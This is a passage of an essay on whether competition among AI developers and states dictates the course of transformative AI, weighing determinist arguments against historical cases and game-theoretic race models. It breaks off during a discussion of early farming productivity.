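# How much do competitive pressures dictate the trajectory of transformative AI?

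## The claim that competition decides, and how history can test it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The companies trying to build it compete for customers, staff and investment, and the governments behind them compete for wealth and military strength. Many people believe this competition has already settled the outcome. They argue that a company that holds back loses its market to a less careful one, and a country that does so falls behind its enemies, so the technology develops in much the same way whatever anyone prefers.

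The belief joins two ideas. Technological determinism is the view that technology follows a largely fixed course and shapes society more than society shapes it. Competitive pressure is the loss of wealth, power or survival that an actor expects or suffers if it declines what its rivals adopt. Together they make a causal claim that applies to the past as much as to the future. People have long used competition to explain the spread of farming, the end of serfdom, the end of British slavery and the rise of the factory. Historians have rival explanations for all four. If competition forced those changes, we should see signs of it in who changed, when, and what happened to those who refused.

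### The Mechanize essay

The boldest recent statement of the claim comes from the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can delay the water with barriers, but it will still reach the same valley floor. They apply this to the choice AI developers think they have between building agents that take over entire jobs and building tools that help human workers. They argue that someone will build the agents because agents are so much more useful, so a developer can only speed this up or wait for others to do it.

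Much of their evidence concerns inventions that two people made at nearly the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran one in Britain that April. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day, February 14, 1876. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought such duplication was normal in science and that discoveries made only once were the exceptions that needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI, with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 trained soon after it became possible. They infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained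 it in 2022.

Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed apart for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farming, street grids, currency, a monarch above a hereditary nobility, tax officials and standing armies. They conclude that a given problem often has only one efficient solution, much as vertebrates and cephalopods separately evolved camera-like eyes.

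They extend the argument from invention to adoption, claiming that efforts to block a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. In their account, societies can restrict a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, or one that would take decades to pay off, such as human cloning, but not one that is unique and immediately useful. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored the printing press, but Protestantism grew anyway. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States government classed strong encryption as a munition, but its controls collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. They consider AI an especially clear case because it could raise output in nearly every kind of work. They expect AI agents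 to win out over tools for a similar reason, since a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without anyone present, whereas even a better vacuum cleaner needs a person in the room.

Barnett and colleagues grant that people may manage to delay or regulate such a technology, but they rule out forgoing it. Simultaneous invention only partly supports that claim. It shows that inventors are replaceable, since Héroult would still have found the aluminium process that year if Hall had given up. That is good evidence against unilateral restraint, meaning holding back without any assurance that rivals will do the same. But we can learn very little from it about what happens when one rule binds Hall, Héroult and everyone else able to try, because nobody attempted that with aluminium.

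### Dafoe's mechanism

The political scientist Allan Dafoe made a scholarly version of the claim ten years earlier, in 2015. He proposed that military and economic competition confines societies to a few workable paths, a mechanism for determinism that he called military-economic adaptationism. The debate over determinism had gone quiet by then. From the 1960s to the 1980s, writers such as Langdon Winner and Jacques Ellul described technology almost as a force with a will of its own. A later generation of sociologists and historians, the constructivists, studied how particular machines came about and found no such force. They found people with different ideas and interests who disagreed about, for instance, what a bicycle should look like. "Determinist" became a term of dismissal. But close-up studies did not explain large regularities, such as the steady rise in the number of transistors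 on a chip.

Dafoe returned to the argument in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, when he was running frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In response to an old saying against determinism, that technology merely opens a door, he said that military-economic competition "forces us through". The argument starts with a new technology that most groups can at first ignore. Then one group uses it in a way that brings more wealth or a stronger army, and its neighbours must either do the same or lose resources to that group. After enough rounds, the practices that remain are the ones that compete well. This is a process of selection, in which a practice spreads because the groups that use it outgrow, conquer or absorb those that do not.

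Conquest can be rare in such a process, because rulers who foresee defeat reform in advance, just as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel before flying it. A historian who reads those rulers' papers may then find plenty of ideology and ambition but hardly any invasions.

That is one reason why Dafoe thinks determinism fits large scales better than small ones. Scholars tend to find choice when they study decisions up close and constraint when they study centuries, and he thinks both can be right. He compares this to studying waves. Someone who watches ripples will trace them to wind and thrown stones, while someone who records water levels around the world will find the effect of the moon. What a handful of AI companies do over five years seems to fall at the small end, where his account leaves the most room for choice. There might be less room if AI sped up growth so much that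 those who refused it fell behind within a few years, as Barnett and colleagues expect.

Dafoe's main case is Japan. As he tells it, the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for 200 to 250 years, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them to stop making guns, until the skill died out. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated their cannon, and promised to come back with more. Fifteen years of upheaval ended in the Meiji Restoration and a government determined to learn everything the West knew. The case fits the theory well, because Japan's choice held only until someone strong enough came to overturn it, but it also held for about two centuries. Dafoe concedes that few cases are as clear, because people imitate the powerful out of admiration as well as fear. He adds that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though governments still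 respond to warnings that a rival is pulling ahead.

### A future nobody picked

Selection of this kind can lead to what Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls an evolutionary future, in which competition between actors makes the world develop in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The outcome must differ persistently and significantly from what the dominant actors would have chosen beforehand, but it need not be bad. A compromise that leaves every great power half satisfied does not count, and neither does competition that somebody set up on purpose, as in elections or consumer markets. Assadi's main historical example is the rise of farming.

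Assadi names three conditions that could prevent such a future. A world government could ban a practice that brings an advantage and enforce the ban on everyone. Strong multilateral coordination could achieve the same without a single ruler. In the 1970s, for example, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited their licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and policed the scheme themselves. States find this harder, because each has reasons to hide how strong it is and no court can hold a sovereign state to its promises. Finally, a strong defensive advantage could let a community ignore what its neighbours adopt, because attackers could not overcome it. Tokugawa Japan, protected by the sea, had something close to this until steamships arrived.

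Suppose that an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are missing. Let *a* be the probability that no world government arises, *b* the probability that strong coordination then fails to arise as well, and *c* the probability that, with both absent, defence gains no strong advantage either. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least *a* × *b* × *c*, and it could be higher because a world government could exist and still fail to steer. Someone who gives each condition an even chance gets one in eight. To get below one in a hundred with equal chances, they would have to give each condition nearly 80 per cent. Assadi endorses no particular estimate and wants only to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility.

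I would doubt the premise before the arithmetic, if only because so much that looks competitively useless has survived.

 

Assadi accepts that constitutions and world religions have for centuries kept features that do not obviously help anyone compete, and that many countries restrict nuclear power to their own disadvantage. Assadi answers that modern times may be unusual. People now live far above subsistence and can afford expensive preferences, and technology changes so fast that selection has no time to favour the institutions that suit any one stage. If growth or invention slows down, selection could catch up. But advanced AI could have the opposite effect, since machines that neither die nor drift from their goals might hold a civilisation to values that some group once chose.

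### Replies to the claim

*Technocalvinism*, by Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, answers the Mechanize essay section by section and likens its outlook to John Calvin's doctrine that God settles who is saved before anyone is born. Drago notes that the essay ends with a job advertisement, and argues that people who truly thought their cause inevitable would not need to recruit for it. The inference is weak, because a firm can be sure that automation is coming and still want to be the one that profits. Drago has a commercial stake too, since his company sells an alternative to automation.

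The historical examples are a stronger objection. Mesoamerican peoples put wheels on toys but built no carts. The usual explanation is that they had no draught animals. Drago replies that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nothing as complex appeared again until at least the fourteenth century AD. The recipe for Roman concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years. These examples are evidence against the idea that every society finds the same technologies in the same order. They are weaker evidence against Dafoe's theory, which concerns what survives contact with a stronger rival. The Aztecs did without carts until people with ocean-going ships conquered them, although the lack of carts had little to do with the conquest.

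Drago also calls the Mechanize position unfalsifiable, and the objection is valid here. Barnett and colleagues exempt any technology that lacks a decisive advantage, but give no way to tell beforehand which technologies have one. Whenever a society successfully goes without a technology, a defender of the rule can say that its advantage must have been small. To test the rule, one has to measure the advantage separately from the outcome, for instance by how quickly adopters pulled ahead of non-adopters.

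Drago's best example of steering is renewable energy. Governments subsidised it while fossil fuels were still cheaper, production grew, costs fell with scale, and it now competes on price, so a deliberate decision changed what the market later favoured. Drago wants the same for AI that assists people, and points out that OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no return. Dafoe is more doubtful, because someone has to see two workable paths that others are not already pursuing and foresee where each leads, when knowing even one such path would be worth a lot of money. Drago's case also relied on AI agents being weak in late 2025, and they have improved a great deal since.

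Another reply is that an enormous amount has sometimes depended on one person's decision. On September 26, 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack, although protocol required him to. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, another Soviet officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo. If individual decisions can matter that much, small differences should add up over time and send societies down separate paths. The argument is strong for catastrophes, which nobody can undo, but weaker for inventions, because a second inventor is usually close behind. Although Dafoe is interested in change over centuries, he told 80,000 Hours that in pivotal moments a lot depends on the character of key individuals, and gave this as a reason for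 working inside DeepMind.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, divide participants in the debate into transformationalists, who expect AI to remake society, and skeptics. They trace the disagreement to three questions that no experiment settles: whether something non-biological can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether technical progress will accelerate, hold steady or stall. People answer these questions largely according to how they read the past. The inventor Ray Kurzweil draws an exponential curve back to the Big Bang. His critic Theodore Modis fits S-shaped curves that flatten out. One of them had internet use levelling off at about 72 per cent, but the American figure has since passed 90. Some of the skeptical evidence that Fisher and Severini collected in January 2025 no longer holds up well, but their point about history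 does not depend on it.

They also think that believing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human ability across a wide range of tasks) is inevitable helps to make it so. People who are convinced it must come will want to have it first, in the hope of a first-mover advantage, a gain that later entrants cannot easily erase. If enough powerful competitors reason this way, they will bring it about. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of a bank run, in which depositors who expect a collapse withdraw their money and cause one. Jedlička objects that recent scenarios of humanity gradually losing control to AI contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out people who organise against that loss. Pressure that rests on expectation is real, but unlike the threat from an army at the border, it can weaken when expectations change.

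### Whether, when, in what form, and who gains

The dispute conflates four questions that competition might settle: whether a change happens, when it happens, what form it takes, and who gains from it. The telephone shows how separate these questions can be. Two nearly identical designs reached the patent office on the same day, so the world was going to have telephones soon, but it was much less certain who would profit. The clerks recorded Bell's application as the fifth filing that day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth, and the timing helped decide who became the telephone's inventor.

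A country can choose what form a technology takes for decades and then lose that choice. Dafoe, following the historian Thomas Hughes, describes how Britain kept local power stations under local control, which arguably suited its idea of democracy, until the costs became excessive around the Second World War and the country switched to a national system. Britain was choosing how to organize its electricity supply, not whether to have one. In Japan, the shoguns postponed a change that their successors had to accept.

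Barnett and colleagues claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and roughly the same way. Their evidence mostly concerns whether technologies are developed, rather than their order or form. In *On Inevitability* (2026), Borretti objects that "inevitable" means little without a number of years attached, since almost anything happens eventually. Over five or ten years, Borretti argues, advanced AI looks far from inevitable, because it depends on two companies in one city, a small pool of researchers who move between them, and hundreds of billions of dollars. Two is a low count, since Google's models are close to theirs, but the industry is certainly concentrated. That makes restraint easier to organise, though it does not show that anyone will organise it.

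The last three matters may be more important than the first to people who have to live through the change. They include how long safety researchers have to work, whether machines assist workers or replace them, and who owns the machines. Proof that transformative AI will exist someday would not settle any of these.

### Questions for the historical cases

Five questions help separate what competition forced from what people decided. They also give some measure of contingency, which is how much an outcome could have differed under the same background conditions.

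- Did societies under the same pressure end differently? If they did, the pressure cannot explain the result alone, and law, geography or the balance between classes has to supply the rest. If they ended alike, competition becomes more plausible, though imitation or a common conqueror could produce the same likeness.
- How fast did rivals displace those who declined? The answer measures the advantage apart from the final outcome, and so gets round the problem of unfalsifiability. A refusal that could last two centuries was a real option in a way that one lasting five years was not.
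- Who had the power to decide, and with which allies? Competition reaches a society through particular people, such as landlords, ministers or factory owners. A coalition, meaning groups with different interests that act together to impose or block a change, may push through something that costs the country money.
- What bound outsiders? A ban at home can simply hand the business to foreigners. Treaties, tariffs and navies can prevent this, and so can verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it.
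- Did the choice last? Some decisions hold only until a stronger rival turns up. Others change what people own and want, so that after a generation few would reverse them.

The surviving record makes history look more determined than it was, because it shows the technologies that spread. Technologies that nobody invented leave no trace. Drago remarks that if the Romans had never made their concrete, no one would know that anything was lacking. A weapon that governments quietly decided against is nearly as hard to see. The choice of which societies to compare can add to the distortion. The essay *No True Scotland* argues that if a society counts as a civilisation only when it has certain technologies, then it is circular to report that all civilisations converged on them. Such a definition excludes the large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas that never developed a state with a complex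 bureaucracy of their own.

Other gaps in the record make the past look less driven by competition than it was. The holdouts that historians can study are mostly those that lasted long enough to leave records. A people who refused a new weapon and lost their land within a generation may have left none. Letters and minutes show people weighing reasons, but the fear of a neighbour may go unmentioned because everyone in the room took it for granted. The bias is extreme for near misses, because if Petrov had guessed wrong, there might be nobody to read about him today.

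A fairer method starts with everyone who faced the pressure at a given date, including those who were defeated or are little known, and tracks what happened to them all. The result also depends on when the tracking ends. Japan would have been near the top of a list of successful refusals in 1850, but by 1870 it would have been the standard example of a failed one.

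## Three ways competition can force a change

Competition can force a change through selection, incentive or belief. Under selection, people who decline the change are displaced. Under incentive, they adopt it early because they foresee losing if they don't. Under belief, they adopt it because they think they are in a race, though their rival may not be racing. These mechanisms often operate together, but at very different speeds, and a measure that stops one may not affect another. For example, better intelligence about a rival can correct a false belief that it is racing, but it won't protect a people whose neighbours really are outgrowing them.

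### Selection

Selection can work without anyone understanding what is happening. In a simple example, a few communities in a region take up a new practice and the rest refuse it. Those who refuse grow at a rate of *r* a year and the adopters at *r* + *s*, where *s* is the growth advantage from the practice. After *t* years, those who refused have multiplied by e^(*rt*) and the adopters by e^((*r* + *s*)*t*). Dividing the second by the first cancels *r*, so the odds of the practice, meaning the number of adopters for each person who refuses, grow as e^(*st*).

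As adopters grow from 1 per cent to 99 per cent of the population, the odds rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so the change takes about 9.2/*s* years.

| Growth advantage per year | Time to go from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 9,200 years |
| 1% | about 920 years |
| 50% | about 18 years |

An annual advantage of 0.1 per cent could eventually carry a practice across a continent, but nobody would notice it, because it amounts to only about 5 per cent more people after fifty years. With an annual advantage of 50 per cent, adopters would go from 1 to 60 per cent of the total in ten years, and a slow legislature could take that long to debate the matter.

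The model tracks only shares, and a group can lose share while growing in numbers and wealth. Non-adopters are in trouble only if adopters want something that both groups cannot have, such as the same land, or can turn their size into military power. The model also ignores copying and conquest, which can move a whole population from one group to the other within a few years. Finally, it assumes that the advantage, *s*, stays constant. If an advantage of 1 per cent lasts only a century, it raises a practice's share from 1 per cent to less than 3 per cent, which supports Assadi's point about rapid technological change.

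Assadi lists remedies that act on different parts of this process. A world government or a strong agreement could tax or punish the practice until *s* fell to zero. A strong defensive advantage would not change *s*, but it would stop the adopters from using their numbers to take anyone's land.

### Incentive

People who foresee selection have a reason to adopt the practice before they are displaced. Whether this foresight traps them depends on what each expects to gain or lose. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to hold back from a dangerous technology or race to build it. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each country. The two games differ only in what a country gets if it races while the other holds back.

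| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2.5 for the racer, 1 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country whose rival holds back gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so both countries race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. Even a perfectly reliable promise from the rival to hold back would not help, because the country would still race to get 4 instead of 3. A treaty that took 1.5 points from any country that raced would remove the incentive to race. A lone racer would then get 2.5 and two racers would get 0.5 each, so holding back would be better whatever the rival did.

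The stag hunt is named for hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. In this game, each country does best by doing what its rival does, whether that is holding back or racing. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) and racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so a country should hold back if *p* is above two-thirds. A credible assurance, such as admitting inspectors, can raise *p* past that point without punishing anyone. A half-point penalty for racing also lowers the threshold from two-thirds to one-third, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the same penalty would leave racing the best choice.

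*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt. Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, since a country that cheats can expect retaliation later. Rewards can also work, as in a pact described in *The IAEA Solution*, where the country that is behind gives up one risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides gain enough from the exchange to keep to it without an outside enforcer.

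Writers on AI disagree about which game describes the race to build it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the case for racing to artificial general intelligence mistakenly treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise models a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt), because the dangers are so great that each state would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes the opposite, that fear of a catastrophe that would hit everyone deters nobody, because the harm appears on both sides of each racer's calculation and cancels out.

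The danger affects a racer's choice only if its own restraint would make the catastrophe less likely. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model in which it sometimes does. Two firms choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate *g* between those extremes. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

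Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger in one number, the effective hazard. When it is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), two firms that are level with safety research cannot keep to its pace forever, because either would gain by breaking away. When it is above (1 − *g*)α, unlimited racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. Between the two values, both racing and keeping pace with safety research can be equilibria, as in a stag hunt.

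In one example from the model, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm with a small lead that slows down against a determined racer ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced, which is enough to keep the race going. Faster safety research makes restraint easier by lowering both cutoffs. More uncomfortably, firms in the model race indefinitely when the danger is mild, even though mild dangers add up.

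The leader's restraint matters in this model because only the most capable system creates risk. A firm that is behind, or is one of many, changes the risk very little by slowing down, and the argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is stronger for such a firm.

### Belief

In a stag hunt, two countries that would both rather hold back will race if each thinks the chance that the other will hold back is below two-thirds. This can happen even if neither is hostile and neither has started racing. Once one country acts on its suspicion, the other has good reason to be suspicious too.

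In the late 1950s, the United States raced to build missiles against a Soviet programme that was moving much more slowly than Americans thought. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, recount that the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", which he later admitted was a bluff. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4.

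But correcting the mistake did not end the build-up, and the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. By then it had the factories and the plans, and a nuclear-armed enemy was still building missiles too. A mistaken belief can start a race that other motives keep going, so it matters how early the belief is corrected. The physicists who feared a German atomic bomb also learned too late that they were wrong.

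Verification is the obvious remedy, but delay weakens it. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that develop models internally and reveal them only on release. The longer the gap between development and release, the further a firm can get ahead before its rival notices. When the danger is moderate, pacing can last only if the gap is short enough.

Fear of falling behind also affects people with far less at stake than a country's security. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. Their taste for risk did not fully explain their unsafe choices, because early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind also mattered. Ministers and chief executives have advisers and more time to think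 than the participants did, but they also have much more to lose.

### Racing to the precipice

A race can be dangerous even when everyone in it has accurate beliefs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

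A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

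Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
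| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always raises the probability of disaster, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower it when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, because weak teams then take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

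Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is safest when the teams have no information, which counts against the hope that openness will calm it. A team without information is cautious because cutting safety may not help it win, whereas a leader who can see a rival just behind has to cut safety to stay in front.

Emery-Xu and colleagues showed how much this depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. They modeled two states in a race where luck also matters, with a parameter called decisiveness that measures how reliably a small lead produces victory. Making capabilities public has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut their precautions drastically. The second effect is stronger only in highly decisive races. In other races, public information is safer than private information, because a state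 gains little by giving up safety for a slightly better chance of winning. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge, but few real states are ignorant of their own abilities.

Timing also matters. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses only once, so it can't respond if it learns that a rival has cheated. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond, which is why transparency helps them. Whether openness is dangerous may depend on whether rivals can see each other early enough to make a bargain, or only near the end of the race.

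Later work mostly agrees with Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of having more competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. But competitors do not always become reckless when a rival is ahead. In the model behind *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind leaves a risky technology unused until it catches up, provided that the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable.

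### Ten thousand years of weapons

These models show what competition could do, but finding out what it has done requires a sample of societies that does not favour the winners. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, came close to this with Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological evidence. They took 35 areas of roughly 100 by 100 kilometres, from Upper Egypt to the Finger Lakes of New York, and identified the political community that held each area at 100-year intervals. This gave them 373 communities over almost 10,000 years, from independent villages to empires. They recorded whether each community had each of 46 military technologies, and combined these records into a score covering metals, projectiles, hand weapons, armour, transport animals and fortifications.

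They then asked which conditions in one century predicted the score in the next. The strongest predictor was a place's existing score. World population, nearness to the Silk Routes across Eurasia, the spread of iron and cavalry, and a language related to those of well-armed societies also predicted it. Farm yields did so in the main analysis but not in every check. The best model accounted for 96 per cent of the variation. Much of that is because weapons persist from one century to the next, but world population, the Silk Routes, iron and cavalry, and farm yields still accounted for 72 per cent without the past score.

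The size of a state, whether in people, territory or layers of hierarchy, had no consistent effect on how its weapons developed. Neither did the sophistication of its government, infrastructure, money and record-keeping. This is surprising because large and sophisticated states did have better weapons, and weapons correlated more closely with size and sophistication than with the calendar date. But once Turchin and colleagues accounted for how well armed a place was and how it was connected to the world, size and sophistication added almost nothing to their predictions of its weapons a century later.

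A society's weapons seem to have depended on its place in a network, and hardly at all on how it governed itself. This is some of the best evidence for the kind of determinism that Dafoe proposed. Competition could have caused this pattern. For example, mounted archers from the steppe threatened the farming societies to their south, which learned to ride and developed better armour, crossbows and walls.

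However, the evidence does not isolate the effect of competition. Merchants and craftsmen, as well as armies, travelled the Silk Routes, so a region could have learned about a weapon from people who posed no threat to it. Simply being near well-armed neighbours did not improve the predictions, which is surprising if fear of neighbours was the main driver. Turchin and colleagues call their causal reading provisional. They also cannot yet separate regions that adopted new weapons from regions that conquerors took over, so they cannot distinguish incentive from selection. The score covers only what people fought with, so it does not show whether weapons dictated anything else about their lives.

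### Rival powers and the pace of adoption

Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System*, a study of the past two centuries, examines the incentive mechanism more directly. They observe that most countries import most of their technology, and that businesses threatened by it lobby governments to keep it out. A government can give in to these businesses if it feels safe, but has a reason to overrule them if it fears attack or coercion. If so, technologies should spread faster when power is divided among many states, because each state then has more potential challengers.

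The study tracked 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 onwards. It measured the concentration of power by each state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel. When concentration was one standard deviation below average, the use of a new technology grew by about 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.26. Changes in concentration helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. Leaving out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict, made the relationship about 20 per cent stronger.

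The concentration of power has the same value for every country in a given year, so the 82,567 observations in the main analysis contain fewer than 200 values of it. Milner and Solstad therefore repeated the test with one observation per year, and the relationship held. Industrial strength is also partly a product of technology, so they removed energy, iron and steel from the measure and found a slightly larger effect. Even so, power has become more or less concentrated only a few times since 1820, often around major wars, and other things changed at the same times.

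Their example of Swedish railways illustrates the mechanism. For more than a quarter of a century, the Swedish parliament debated state funding for railways and rejected it. Opponents argued, among other things, that trains might spread cholera. Private schemes in the 1840s failed. After the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, more than a thousand miles away, Swedish politicians began to worry about how a war among the great powers could affect them. Parliament soon approved large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later oversaw the financing as minister of finance, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s, railways were taking almost 15 per cent of government revenue.

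The war made defence seem more urgent, which let the railway's supporters win a domestic argument they had been losing. Nobody had invaded Sweden, and its politicians had long known that trains could carry troops. Sweden would very probably have built railways eventually, but the war helps to explain why it started in the 1850s and why the state took charge. This fits Milner and Solstad's wider evidence, which concerns how fast countries adopted technologies that nearly all of them adopted in the end.

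### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Japan shows what can happen when such pressure disappears for a long time. When guns arrived in 1543, rival lords were fighting for survival, and Morillo (1995), in *Guns and Government*, treats their domains as separate states. Strong lords bought guns and later had them made. Individual domains were already fielding tens of thousands of men by the 1540s and 1550s, and muskets played no significant part in battle until the early 1560s, so guns did not create these large armies. Morillo concludes that better government came before guns and allowed the lords to use them well.

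In the late sixteenth century, the warlords Oda Nobunaga and Toyotomi Hideyoshi unified Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who took power after them, made it a stable state, in effect a world government on the scale of an archipelago. The domains survived but no longer fought each other, the rulers now wanted stability, and the development of weapons almost stopped.

The popular story that Japan deliberately gave up the gun owes much to Noel Perrin's 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*. Historians of Japan have since objected that guns never went away. Lords kept them in their armouries, and farmers used them to drive wild animals off their crops. Morillo's explanation does not require a deliberate renunciation, because rulers without military rivals had little reason to pay for better weapons. Japan is therefore a better example of what happens when competition stops than of a society rejecting a useful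 technology.

The peace held only within Japan. If a foreign power's military capacity grows 1 per cent a year faster than a country's own, its relative strength increases twelvefold over 250 years. A country that keeps foreigners out may not notice this until they arrive, as Perry did in 1853. Competition then revived inside Japan, and lords from the outlying domains, which had always kept some independence, played a leading part in overthrowing the shogunate.

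## The rise of farming

About 11,500 years ago, people in Southwest Asia began to grow domesticated wheat and barley. Others took up farming independently in China, Mexico, the Andes, New Guinea and a few more places, perhaps a dozen in all. Before farming, everyone lived by hunting and gathering, or foraging. Hardly anyone does now, which is why writers who think that competition overrides choice often use farming as their first example.

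Assadi argues that farming spread because it gets more food out of a piece of land than foraging does, and so supports more people there. As farmers multiply, they come into conflict with foragers over land, and they tend to win because there are more of them. The foragers leave, die or start farming themselves. After some thousands of years, nearly everyone farms, although early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than foragers. In a 1987 essay quoted in Good on Paper's *The invention of agriculture*, the geographer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race" and described people choosing to produce more food when they could have limited their numbers. Assadi replies that farming wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it.

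The evidence is strong that farming could feed a family on far less land than foraging. *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property* (Bowles and Choi, 2019) cites an estimate that one hectare of wheat, grown by early European farmers' methods, could provide more than two-thirds of the calories a family of five needs. Foragers ranged over about 60 square kilometres per family, about 4,000 times the 1.5 hectares of wheat that would feed one.

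The rest of the argument is harder to establish. If farming had made life easier, people would have adopted it willingly, without competitive pressure. And if farming spread only because farmers taught their neighbours, it did not depend on farmers outgrowing or conquering other groups.

### More work for less food

*Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging* (Bowles, 2011) compares the calories that farmers and foragers got from an hour's work. Nobody can measure this for the first farmers, so Bowles used figures for 15 crops that recent peoples grew with hand tools and for five foraging populations. The hours included husking and grinding, which can take up half of a cereal farmer's working time, and labour spent on grain that was later lost in storage or set aside as seed. Farmers averaged 1,041 kilocalories an hour and foragers 1,662, so farming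 yielded about 63 per cent as much.

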